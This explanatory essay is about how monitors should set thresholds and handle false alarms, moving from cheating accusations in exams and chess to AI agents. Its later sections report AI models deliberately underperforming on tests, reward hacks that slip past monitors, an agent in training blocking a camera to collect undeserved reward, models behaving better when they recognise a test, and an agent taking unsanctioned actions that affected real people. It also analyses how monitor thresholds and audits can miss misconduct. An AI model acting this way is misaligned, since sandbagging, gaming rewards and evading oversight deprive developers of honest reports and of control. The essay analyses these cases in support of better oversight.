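Having someone repeat a performance under supervision tests their ability more directly than any explanation does. The best-known example is Jaime Escalante's calculus class at Garfield High School in East Los Angeles, whose students were mostly low-income Mexican Americans. In 1982 all 18 of his students passed the Advanced Placement calculus exam, seven with the top score. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the exam, then invalidated 14 of the scores. Twelve of those 14 students retook the exam and all 12 passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaime Escalante dies at 79*.

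Many people at Garfield believed that ETS would not have questioned the scores of white students. ETS denied this and said it had found suspicious similarities between the students' solutions. Several students had reportedly made the same error on the sixth problem and used the same unusual variable names. That is better evidence than surprisingly high scores, since skill would not explain shared mistakes but copying would. Students with the same teacher may honestly share habits and notation, though, so the right baseline for similarity is another class that learned together. The high scores should not have been a great surprise, since 14 of Escalante's 15 students had passed the year before.

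The film *Stand and Deliver* made the retest famous as a vindication. Jay Mathews, a reporter who spent five years investigating the case, writes in *Sad tales of AP tests gone wrong* (2013) that at least nine students cheated on the first exam, but that the retest proved they knew the material. Two students told him that some cheating took place, although they later took it back. *The Mathematics of Pride* (1989), a Los Angeles Times review of his book, says he presented evidence that the similar answers to one question were hardly a coincidence.

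Both conclusions can be right, because the student was accused of copying and a retest only measures knowledge. Suppose a student who knows calculus has a 90% chance of passing the retest and one who doesn't has a 10% chance. Passing then multiplies by nine the odds that the student knows calculus. But a student who knows calculus has the same 90% chance of passing whether or not they copied an answer. The likelihood ratio between those two cases is 1, so passing is no evidence for either one over the other.

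### When a retest is unfair

Failing a retest is weak evidence too if the student has had time to forget. Mathews describes a boy whose government examination in May became invalid because the supervisor allowed too much time. He retook it in October, five months after the course ended, and was less well prepared.

Chance also makes an exceptional result hard to repeat. Suppose a student whose scores average 600, with a standard deviation of 30, scores 660 on a good day. The student has only about a 2% chance of reaching 660 again on a retest. A fair reviewer checks whether the new score is consistent with the old one, allowing for chance in both.

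Officials should not treat a retest as the only evidence that counts, either. Brian Dalton, a high school senior in New York, took the SAT again in 1991 and scored 410 points higher. He credited a preparation course (Ponessa, 1996, *Court Backs Test-Taker in Suit Against ETS*), but the Educational Testing Service (ETS) suspected that somebody else had taken the test for him. Dalton submitted evidence that he had taken it himself, but several members of the review board thought the evidence was irrelevant and that only a successful retest could validate his score. In *Dalton v Educational Testing Serv* (1995), the Court of Appeals of New York ruled that ETS had broken its contract by not considering his evidence in good faith. The court did not order ETS to release the score, because nobody had yet established whether it was valid.

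New York law (New York State Senate, *§ 344-b. Due process*, 2014) requires a testing agency that withholds a score to send the student a summary of the evidence and allow 15 working days for a response. The agency can cancel the score only if an investigation finds substantial evidence. Even then, the student can choose between a refund, a free private retest, and arbitration or a court review. If the retest score is higher, the agency must report it.

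A retest can burden mostly honest people. At Crescenta Valley High School in California, seven of 79 students admitted copying answers or opening their test booklets too soon during a biology exam. ETS invalidated the scores, and more than 50 students and parents protested outside the retest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *50 Students, Parents Boycott Retest for Invalidated Exam*. Thirteen students faced months of college before their new scores arrived. One of them had to enroll in two biology classes while she waited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Students Sue Testing Firm Over Disqualified Scores*. Honest students therefore have good reasons to refuse a retest, so a refusal should not be treated as an admission of cheating.

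### Rerunning an AI agent

An AI agent is much easier to retest. A developer can give it the same task many times in a fresh environment, without internet access or the files that made cheating possible. If the agent can honestly solve the task 30% of the time, it will still fail five runs in a row about 17% of the time, so five failures would not show that the original success was dishonest. The chance of it failing 20 runs in a row is less than 0.1%.

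A successful rerun has the same limit as the Garfield retest. MiniMax-M2.5 could still solve some of the Commit0 tasks after the benchmark's maintainers removed the old version history, but solving a task then wouldn't show whether the model had copied the answer the first time. An agent may also behave better on a rerun if it recognizes that it is being supervised.

### One flagged result, step by step

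Suppose an AI agent has to speed up a company's program for processing customer records. The previous model made it 3 times faster. The new one reports a speedup of 40 times, and the monitor flags the result. As in the earlier example of coding agents, 1% of the work involves cheating, and a sudden large speedup is 30 times as likely from cheating as from honest work. The odds of cheating are therefore 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%. All the figures are invented.

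| Check | Finding | Effect on the odds | Odds of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the score for this task | The original program was unusually slow | Factor of 30 becomes 10 | 10 to 99 |
| Run the code on new data with a separate timer | The output is correct and the code is still fast | Divide by 5 | 2 to 99 |
| Search the record of files and connections | The agent downloaded a code library that the task didn't mention | Multiply by 5 | 10 to 99 |
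| Run the task ten more times without internet access | Four runs reach a similar speed | Divide by 4 | 2.5 to 99 |

The recalculation takes minutes. Its result replaces the monitor's original factor of 30, because both figures describe the same speedup. Running the code on new data also takes little effort, and it would expose an agent that had saved its answers or tampered with the clock. Each later factor has to allow for the results of the earlier checks. At the third step, for instance, the factor depends on how often a cheat whose code had already worked on new data would have downloaded such a library.

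Stopping after the second check because the code works would be a mistake. The record of the agent's actions is the only check that bears directly on how it got the result, and here it raises a new suspicion. The reruns then show that the agent can reach that speed without the library. They reduce the odds of misbehavior only by a factor of four, since an agent that could do the work might still have taken a shortcut the first time.

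Odds of 2.5 to 99 are about 1 to 40. If an unnecessary review is a fiftieth as bad as missing a cheat, a review is justified whenever the odds of cheating are above 1 to 50, so a person should review this case. The reviewer should see all of these findings, including those in the agent's favor, and ask the agent why the new program is faster. Suppose it answers that the old program sorted the whole file again for every customer, while the new one sorts it once. The speedup should then grow with the number of customers, and a test on a larger file confirms that it does. The reviewer also reads the code and finds that the library only opens an old file format.

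The speedup is real, so the company can use the code. The developer should record the flag as a false alarm about cheating and add the run to the baseline. If the task's rules prohibited downloads, the agent's download of the library was a separate violation, however good the code is.

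## What wrongful suspicion costs and how the watched respond

After a false alarm, whoever runs the monitor can correct the record and improve the baseline, but this helps a person much less once their name is public. Anyone choosing a threshold needs some idea of this harm and of how honest subjects behave once they know that a strong performance may bring suspicion.

### Two accused grandmasters

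From September 2023, Vladimir Kramnik posted statistics on social media that cast doubt on other players' honesty. He focused much of his attention on Titled Tuesday, a weekly online tournament on Chess.com, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". He said he had accused nobody and was only publishing data and asking for investigations.

According to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the Czech grandmaster David Navara said Kramnik's posts had caused him trouble sleeping and concentrating, panic attacks and, in June 2024, acute suicidal thoughts. His rapid chess rating fell by 68 points. Kramnik replied that Navara had misunderstood one post, which Kramnik had promptly clarified, and that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his distress. Kramnik also sued Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom for defamation.

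A fall in a player's rating can lead to further suspicion. If his form recovers before his rating does, he is underrated and more likely to set off a false alarm.

Daniel Naroditsky was an American grandmaster with a large following for his teaching videos and livestreams. Kramnik publicly questioned his honesty from 2024 onward, and Naroditsky denied cheating. Regan examined his Titled Tuesday games for FIDE and found no evidence of it. Friends said he lost weight from stress and became obsessed with proving his innocence, though Kramnik dismissed their statements as unsubstantiated opinion. In his last livestream, Naroditsky said that "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions" (ABC News, *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating*, 2026). A player in that position can't easily win back his reputation online, because each good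 result may renew the suspicion.

Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. According to ABC News, a toxicology report found that he died of an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating and false accusations of it, mentioned his death as context and did not suggest that the accusations had caused it.

### The ethics decision of July 2026

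The Fair Play Commission and FIDE's Management Board both filed complaints against Kramnik. On July 3, 2026, three members of FIDE's ethics commission upheld eight of the eleven charges.

| Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Bullying, including cyberbullying | Upheld unanimously |
| Failure to be a positive role model | Upheld unanimously |
| Disrespect for others' dignity | Upheld 2 to 1 |
| Harassment and vilification | Upheld 2 to 1 |
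| Psychological abuse | Upheld 2 to 1 |
| Unjustified accusations | Upheld 2 to 1 |
| Reckless accusations of cheating | Upheld 2 to 1 |
| Failure to cooperate with the investigation | Upheld 2 to 1 |
| Breach of integrity and honesty | Dismissed 2 to 1 |
| Breach of responsibility and accountability | Dismissed 2 to 1 |
| Causing reputational harm | Dismissed 2 to 1 |

They banned him from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years, but suspended the second year on condition that he commits no further breach during a three-year probation. He must also do 12 months of unpaid service for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000.

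The majority dismissed the integrity charge partly because Kramnik had offered to help FIDE detect cheating. It dismissed the charge of reputational harm because the players concerned had not brought it themselves.

The ethics commission did not rule on whether Kramnik's method works. He had not fully disclosed it, and he refused to answer the investigators' questions because he disputed their authority. He also objected that their experts had studied winning streaks, whereas he looks for "overperforming streaks". The commission accepted that the experts' report, based on partial information, could not definitively prove the method unreliable. The majority still held that a scientifically unvalidated method was too weak a basis for public accusations. These conclusions are compatible because an untested method may turn out to be good, but nobody knows how many honest players it flags until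 somebody tests it.

The majority added that even if Kramnik's analysis had justified a private inquiry, it would not have justified public accusations. This fits the rule that the more harm a mistaken action would do, the stronger the evidence it requires. If wrongly naming a player is 500 times as harmful as wrongly opening a confidential review, then naming one requires a likelihood ratio 500 times as high. FIDE also points out that the people responsible for the other anti-cheating systems don't publish results about named players. Publishing a ranking of players by any suspicious statistic would be especially unfair, because someone has to come top even if nobody cheated.

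The ethics commission also noted that a search for overperforming streaks inevitably singles out people who play long series of games on livestreams. These players will produce a greater number of rare streaks by chance, as the analyses of Nakamura's record showed.

Khaled Arfa, who chaired the panel, dissented on five of the charges that the majority upheld. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, that Kramnik's aim was to prompt investigations, and that several leading players had voiced similar suspicions. The majority answered that the posts should be judged by how a reasonable observer would understand them, and that general worries about online cheating don't justify accusing a particular person. The majority has the better argument on the first point, because repeatedly putting a player's name beside the word "cheating" does the same damage whether or not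 the author leaves the conclusion to the reader.

Kramnik called the verdict unlawful. He appealed and alleged repeated procedural violations (Алешин, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*, July 10, 2026). He later took the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which set a hearing for December 4, 2026 (РИА Новости, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026). He is also seeking about $675,000 in damages from FIDE in a Lausanne court. The arbitration court had not announced a ruling by December 5, so the findings and the ban could still change.

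### Holding back to avoid suspicion

People who expect good results to bring suspicion have a reason to produce fewer of them. A similar problem arose in planned economies, where a factory that beat this year's target would get a higher one next year, so managers had a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect because the target moves up easily and rarely comes down.

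The same thing can happen with a monitor. Suppose an insurance company hires a clerk for two months and pays $10 per claim. The clerk can honestly process 100 claims a month, while colleagues manage about 60. The company's fraud monitor flags anyone who processes more than 80 a month. After a flag, a supervisor goes through every file with the clerk, who then has time for only 50 claims in the second month.

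| The clerk's choice | First month | Second month | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at full speed and draw a flag | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Stop at 75 claims, then work at full speed | $750 | $1,000 | $1,750 |

Holding back pays $250 more. In the second month the clerk has no reason to hold back, since the job is about to end. In general, an honest subject who cares only about pay does better by holding back when

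pay given up now < increase in the chance of a flag × cost of being flagged

Here the clerk gives up $250 to avoid a certain loss of $500. If working at full speed had only a 40% chance of triggering a flag, the expected loss would be $200, and the clerk would do better to work at full speed. The same would be true if the flag were certain but the clerk lost only 20 claims to the review. A company can therefore reduce the problem by raising fewer false alarms or making its reviews less burdensome.

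Colleagues who process 60 claims never face this choice, so the monitor discourages only the most capable honest clerks. A dishonest clerk who knows the threshold will also stay below 80. The company then loses some honest work and some of the evidence the monitor was supposed to find.

Martin Weitzman analyzed the problem over many years in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a manager earns a bonus of b for each unit produced above the target, and the planner adds a fraction λ of any excess to the next target. Let r be the interest rate at which the manager discounts future income. One more unit this year earns b now but reduces later bonuses, so its value to the manager is only

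b × r / (r + λ)

With an interest rate of 10% and a λ of 40%, this is one fifth of b, so a bonus that looks generous has lost most of its incentive. The incentive is even weaker if the manager cares more about the future (a lower r).

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), by Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, studies a planner who doesn't know how productive a firm is and uses its first-period results to set terms for the second. The planner would often do better to promise that good results won't bring tougher targets, but it can't make the promise binding, so the promise is hard to believe. A productive firm may therefore imitate an unproductive one, and the planner may have to offer larger first-period rewards to find out which kind of firm it is. Someone running a monitor faces a similar difficulty, because an assurance that honest high performers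 have nothing to fear will not persuade people who have watched a colleague go through a long investigation.

These models are about production targets and don't measure how often honest people hold back because of a fraud monitor. The incentive to hold back is probably weak in tournament chess, where it means losing games and prize money. It should be stronger where one more success brings little reward and being flagged leads to months of trouble.

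### What Medicare's audits achieved

Scrutiny can also make people stop doing things they shouldn't have been doing. Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people and some people with disabilities, audits hospitals to find medically unnecessary admissions and reclaim the payments. *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers* (Shi, 2021) uses differences in the intensity of monitoring, across hospitals and across patients, that plausibly had nothing to do with how wasteful the hospitals were. If admissions fall more where monitoring is more intense for reasons unrelated to waste, the monitoring is the likely cause. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly audited hospitals could mislead, because auditors may concentrate on the most wasteful ones.

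Hospitals did respond by admitting fewer patients. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023), a later version of the study, estimated that every dollar Medicare spent on monitoring saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals no longer provided rather than from payments that auditors reclaimed. Counting only the improper payments that auditors catch would therefore greatly understate what the program achieved.

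Those savings would not be worthwhile if hospitals had turned away people who needed treatment. Shi examined the health of patients whose admission depended on how closely Medicare was monitoring hospitals, and found no evidence of harm. This suggests that the audits mainly deterred care of little value, though a few patients could have been harmed without it showing in the average.

Hospitals also spent money to comply. In a 2021 draft, Shi estimated that they spent $173 for every $1,000 Medicare saved. If the same ratio held for the later estimate of savings, hospitals would have spent about $4 to $5 for every dollar Medicare spent on monitoring, still far less than the savings. The 2023 version adds that hospitals incurred most of their administrative costs upfront, partly for technology to judge whether care was medically necessary. That technology could keep reducing waste long after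 a hospital had paid for it.

None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. Hospitals that rarely admitted anyone unnecessarily may also have had to pay for compliance, and the average cost doesn't show how much they paid.

Medicare's auditors check whether an admission was necessary, so a hospital can reduce its risk by making fewer unnecessary admissions. But the clerk's monitor flags high output, so the easiest way for an honest clerk to avoid a flag is to do less work. A monitor that scores misconduct directly is therefore more likely to deter it without discouraging good work. Hospitals might still avoid justified admissions that are hard to document, which is why the evidence on patients' health matters.

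### False alarms as training penalties

In tests, some AI models have deliberately underperformed after reading that high scores would bring restrictions. Training can cause a similar loss of performance even when the model isn't trying to underperform. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to favor the behavior that earned more reward. If the developer reduces the reward whenever a monitor raises a flag, the model will learn to avoid whatever the monitor flags, including honest work.

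Suppose a coding model can solve a task in four ways, and each flag costs it one point. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of solution | Reward before penalties | Chance of a flag | Average reward after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest solution | 0.60 | 1% | 0.59 |
| Unusual and better honest solution | 0.90 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Obvious reward hack | 1.00 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Reward hack the monitor usually misses | 1.00 | 20% | 0.80 |

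The penalty works well against the obvious hack. But false alarms also make the better honest solution less rewarding than the ordinary one, so training will tend to remove the better solution. If the model finds the hack that the monitor usually misses, training will favor that hack over everything else.

Raising the penalty to three points per flag would stop the model from learning the hidden hack, but it would also make the model even less likely to learn the unusual honest solution. The hack would average 0.40, the ordinary solution 0.57, and the unusual honest solution −0.30.

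Reducing the false alarms works better. If a second check cleared nine in ten of the false flags on unusual honest work, without clearing any hacks, the chance of penalizing that work would fall to 4%. With the original one-point penalty, the unusual solution would then average 0.86, more than either hack. Such a review can therefore make the model more capable and more honest, but only if the reviewer can tell an unusual solution from a hack. The developer could save effort by reviewing only the flagged runs with the highest rewards.

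The overall false-alarm rate can hide the damage. If 1% of the model's honest solutions are of the unusual kind before training, the monitor will flag about 1.4% of honest work. Once training removes those solutions, the rate will fall to 1%. The monitor will seem more accurate, but only because the model has stopped producing the work that the monitor got wrong. To detect this, a developer could keep a fixed set of excellent honest solutions and test the monitor on it throughout training. It would also help to compare the model's work on tasks where cheating is impossible with that of a model trained without the penalty.

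A false alarm does less lasting harm when the developer uses flags only to decide which runs a person should read. An honest run may then wait for review, but the mistake doesn't change how the model behaves next time.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can judge

Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to prevent some reward hacks without having to detect them. Their paper, *MONA* (2025, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), deals with hacks that take several steps, where an early action looks harmless but sets up an undeserved reward later.

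In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, however much later they come. MONA cuts that connection and has an overseer judge each action when the model takes it:

ordinary credit for a step = reward at that step + rewards at later steps

MONA's credit for a step = reward at that step + the overseer's approval of the step

The training is myopic (short-sighted) because later rewards don't count toward earlier actions, but the overseer still considers whether an action is likely to be useful later when deciding whether to approve it.

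In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, because easy tests made the later reward more likely. MONA instead rewarded the tests based on an overseer's judgment of their quality, regardless of whether the code passed, and the model did not learn to make them too easy.

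In another experiment, an agent in a simple simulated world pushed boxes into a hole while a camera watched. The agent was meant to deliver only one box. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera's view so that it could deliver more, but training with MONA did not.

The overseer in these experiments could protect against the hack without recognizing it, as long as it gave no special approval to the step that made the hack possible. A monitor that subtracts points can't do this, because it has to detect the hack first, and it will sometimes penalize honest work by mistake.

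But the same restriction applies to good strategies. If an early step is valuable for reasons the overseer can't see, MONA gives the model no credit for later success, so the model has little chance to learn that step. For example, commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was strange. If human professionals had approved or rejected each move during training, and moves had earned no credit for later wins, AlphaGo probably would not have learned to play move 37.

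Farquhar and colleagues accept this trade-off. A developer who uses MONA gives up some strategies that no overseer can evaluate, because some of them may be harmful. How much the developer loses depends on the overseer. An overseer that could follow the consequences of move 37, or test it by playing out the rest of the game many times, would have approved it.

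## Changing the threshold as a trusted system grows more capable

Developers set a monitor's threshold for one version of an AI system, and a few months later they replace that version with a more capable one. By then the old version may have a long record of good behavior, which is a reason to relax the threshold because misconduct seems rare. But a more capable system can do more damage, so there is also a reason to tighten it. Honest scores also rise with capability, so the old threshold will produce more false alarms.

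### A fixed threshold and a better model

In a hypothetical example, a monitor scores an AI agent's work and flags anything above 3. Scores for honest work follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for misconduct follow a curve of the same width around 3.5. In 100,000 honest tasks, the monitor will raise about 135 false alarms. If there are also 100 dishonest tasks, it will catch about 69 of them, so about a third of its flags will be right.

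Now the developer releases a model whose honest scores average 1 instead of 0. Its typical work would have ranked in the top sixth of the old model's. If the baseline isn't updated, honest work will pass a score of 3 much more often, because that score is only two standard deviations above the new average.

| Rise in honest ability | Threshold | False alarms in 100,000 honest tasks | Misconduct caught | Share of flags that are right |
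|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 135 | 69% | 34% |
| One standard deviation | 3 | 2,275 | 69% | 3% |
| One standard deviation | 4 | 135 | 31% | 19% |
| Two standard deviations | 3 | 15,900 | 69% | 0.4% |
| Two standard deviations | 5 | 135 | 7% | 5% |

The agent is equally honest in every row. Underrated chess players have the same problem when their ratings lag behind their strength. If each flag takes 15 minutes to review, a rise of one standard deviation would increase the reviewers' work from about 50 hours to nearly 600, and about 33 of every 34 flags would be wrong. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss real cases too.

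Raising the threshold to 4 brings the false alarms back to 135, but the monitor then catches only 31% of the misconduct.

### What a new baseline can restore

Another remedy is to measure the new model's honest scores and set the threshold relative to their average. In this example, that has the same effect as raising the threshold to 4, because 4 is three standard deviations above the new average. Detection falls by the same amount, since honest work now fills part of the range that used to indicate cheating. Changing the threshold can't widen the gap between the average scores for honest and dishonest work, which has shrunk from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.5.

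Detection falls only if misconduct scores the same as before. An agent that copies a stored answer gets the same score whatever its ability, but one that takes a hint and does the rest itself will score higher as its skill improves. If the average score for misconduct also rose by 1, to 4.5, the new baseline would again catch 69% with 135 false alarms. A developer therefore needs to measure dishonest scores as well as honest ones. On a test with a maximum score, both will eventually reach that maximum.

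Setting a new baseline is still better than raising the threshold for every subject, because models improve unevenly. Suppose the new model has gained two standard deviations at programming and nothing at biology. A threshold of 4 for both would produce about 2,275 false alarms per 100,000 honest programming tasks. In biology it would produce about 3, but it would catch only 31% of the misconduct, while the old threshold would have caught 69% with an acceptable number of false alarms.

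The runs used to set the baseline have to be free of misconduct. If 5% of them contain undetected misconduct, the measured average of the old model's scores rises from 0 to about 0.18 and the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.26. A threshold three standard deviations above the average then rises from 3 to about 3.95, and detection falls from 69% to 33%. A small amount of misconduct in the baseline can therefore hide as much later misconduct as a large gain in ability can.

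Sometimes nobody can find tasks hard enough to measure what a new model can do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still thought the model was roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a model's honest range has no known upper end, a reviewer can't use the baseline to judge whether an extraordinary result lies outside that range.

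### Trust and capability in the cost rule

How much detection a developer should give up to avoid false alarms depends on the cost rule. The likelihood ratio it requires for a flag is the number of honest tasks for each dishonest one, divided by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is

exp(d × (x − m))

where d is the distance between their averages and m is the point halfway between them. For the old model, d is 3.5 and m is 1.75, so a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 79. With 1,000 honest tasks for every dishonest one, that is the right place for the threshold if a miss is about 12.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For the new model, d is 2.5 and m is 2.25, and the ratio reaches 79 at a score of 4. If nothing but honest ability has changed, the developer should therefore raise the threshold to 4 and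 accept the loss of detection.

After a rise of two standard deviations, the same rule would put the threshold at about 5.7, where the monitor would catch less than 2% of the misconduct. The score would be nearly useless, so the developer would need to score something else.

If a long record shows that the base rate of misconduct is a tenth of what the developer assumed, the likelihood ratio required for a flag rises tenfold, so the monitor should flag less. But a more capable system can also do more harm when the monitor misses misconduct. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the potential harm from an agent's errors or overreach grows with its access and with the stakes of its work. If a miss becomes ten times as bad, the required ratio falls tenfold, which cancels the increase from the lower base rate.

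| What has changed | Likelihood ratio required | Threshold for the old model | Threshold for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trust nor the cost of a miss | 79 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Misconduct is ten times rarer | 794 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| A miss is ten times as bad | 8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Both | 79 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

All the thresholds are on the original scale. For the new model, a developer who thinks a miss has become ten times as bad, and has no new reason to trust the model, should set the threshold at 3.1. That is almost the same as the old threshold and would produce about 1,900 false alarms per 100,000 honest tasks. So keeping an old threshold may be right, but the developer should know how many false alarms it will cause and have a reason for accepting them.

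In practice, trust and capability are linked, because people give a trusted system more to do. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing what they produce, but highly plausible if models routinely do such work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. A developer who responds to a good record by removing human review therefore increases the harm that undetected misbehavior could do, which may cancel the benefit of the record.

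False alarms can also do more harm as an agent takes on longer projects. Interrupting an agent halfway through a week-long project wastes more work than interrupting one that answers short questions, so there is reason to send flags on long projects to a reviewer without stopping the agent.

### How many clean audits justify trust

Suppose a developer picks n tasks at random, audits each one thoroughly and finds no misconduct. If the true rate of misconduct is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

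(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean audits, the misconduct rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. Showing that the rate is no more than 1 task in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean audits, or 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

The bound is deliberately more cautious than a best guess. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after n clean audits would be 1/(n + 2), about a third of the bound. Both figures fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of clean audits, so a tenfold gain in trust requires about ten times as many.

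The audits must also be able to detect misconduct. If each audit would catch a share s of it, the bound becomes 3/(n × s), so missing half of all misconduct doubles the bound. If the audits can't detect some kind of misconduct at all, no number of clean results can limit how often it might occur. Similarly, audits limited to flagged tasks can't measure how much misconduct the monitor misses.

Audits sometimes miss misbehavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan for break-ins by Claude models overlooked one of the four cases because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, because models may behave better when they recognize a test.

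A large number of tasks may provide much less evidence than it seems to. All four break-ins occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. If misconduct depends on the setting, 30,000 clean tasks from 30 settings are strong evidence about those settings, but the agent could still misbehave in up to about 10% of other settings.

A system's record in one setting also may not apply in another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The true rate in that setting could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to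 35%, which thousands of clean audits of office work would not have predicted.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the audited system is the one the developer is about to use. A new model breaks that assumption.

### What experience with earlier models is worth

A developer can't count an old model's audit record in full toward a new model. But starting again from zero audits seems wasteful, since successive models from one company often share much of their training.

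One way to combine the two is to estimate the chance that the new model behaves differently. Suppose the old model's misconduct rate was 1 in 10,000. The developer thinks there is a 95% chance that the new model is the same and a 5% chance that its rate is 1 in 100. The average rate is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or about 1 in 1,700. The small chance of a change accounts for most of the risk and makes misconduct about six times as likely as the old record suggests.

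Yet the old record also helps a developer regain trust much faster. If the new model misbehaves in 1 of 100 cases, there is only about a 5% chance that 300 random audits would all be clean. Clean results would therefore lower the chance that the model has changed in this way from 5% to about 0.3%, and bring its average misbehavior rate to about 1 in 7,900. Without the old record, a developer would have needed tens of thousands of audits for similar trust. But if the changed model's rate were 1 in 1,000, the check would take about 3,000 audits, and it would not detect the change if the model misbehaved only in situations that nobody audited.

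Anthropic has relied on continuity between models in several risk assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its conclusions to future models, within a specified scope. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", based partly on experience with prior models. In an appendix, it cited Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with those models as evidence against deception that would undermine evaluations.

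Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more elaborate argument that severe misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies the developer did not intend) is very unlikely to be both pervasive in Anthropic's models and unknown to the company. The table lists the four supporting claims.

| Evidence | How likely the evidence makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
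| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

None of the four alone supports "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them, which is reasonable to the extent that they could not all be wrong for the same reason. But if Anthropic's tests can't detect some form of misalignment, they would have missed it in the earlier models too, and both the experience with those models and the new assessment would look reassuring. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

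METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

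METR's reason for agreeing weakens the case for relaxing a threshold. If earlier models did no serious harm because they weren't able to, a badly intentioned model would have left the same clean record as a well-intentioned one. The record is then no evidence that those models had good intentions, let alone that a new model able to do serious harm has them.

The record is more useful for misconduct that needs little skill. Much weaker models could copy an answer from a file, so an earlier model's record of never doing so despite many chances is real evidence. That model probably could not have quietly sabotaged a research project over several weeks. A developer should therefore keep separate records for different kinds of misconduct, and count only the tasks in which the earlier model could have carried out that kind. Anthropic did not treat the passage of time as a reason for more confidence.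 It raised its risk rating from very low to low between February and August, even though its record had grown six months longer.

### Relax, tighten or re-estimate

The best argument for relaxing a threshold as a good record grows is that the record is evidence. A monitor that ignores this record keeps interrupting a subject who has given no cause for suspicion, and an honest subject has no other way to earn more freedom. Card-fraud screens that use a customer's payment history already work like this. Anthropic's programs for vetted security professionals also place fewer restrictions on people with an established record. Anthropic's argument from earlier models rests on the same idea, although Anthropic uses it to assess risk, not to argue for less monitoring. However, a subject who planned to misbehave only when it mattered would build up the same record as an honest one.

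People who favor tightening the threshold as capability grows argue that a needless review takes perhaps fifteen minutes, while a single missed act of sabotage might be impossible to undo. UK AISI's point about access and stakes supports this policy, and Anthropic takes the same approach to misuse. According to its February report, Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower level of protection, while the more capable Opus 4.6 had enhanced protections, including real-time classifiers and controls against model theft.

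Lowering the threshold is dangerous when the score measures rarity. Suppose a developer decides that a miss has become ten times as bad and lowers the threshold from 3 to 2.3, but forgets to update the baseline for the new model. The monitor would then raise about 9,000 false alarms per 100,000 honest tasks, compared with about 1,900 at the correct threshold of 3.1. Nearly all the extra alarms would be for good honest work.

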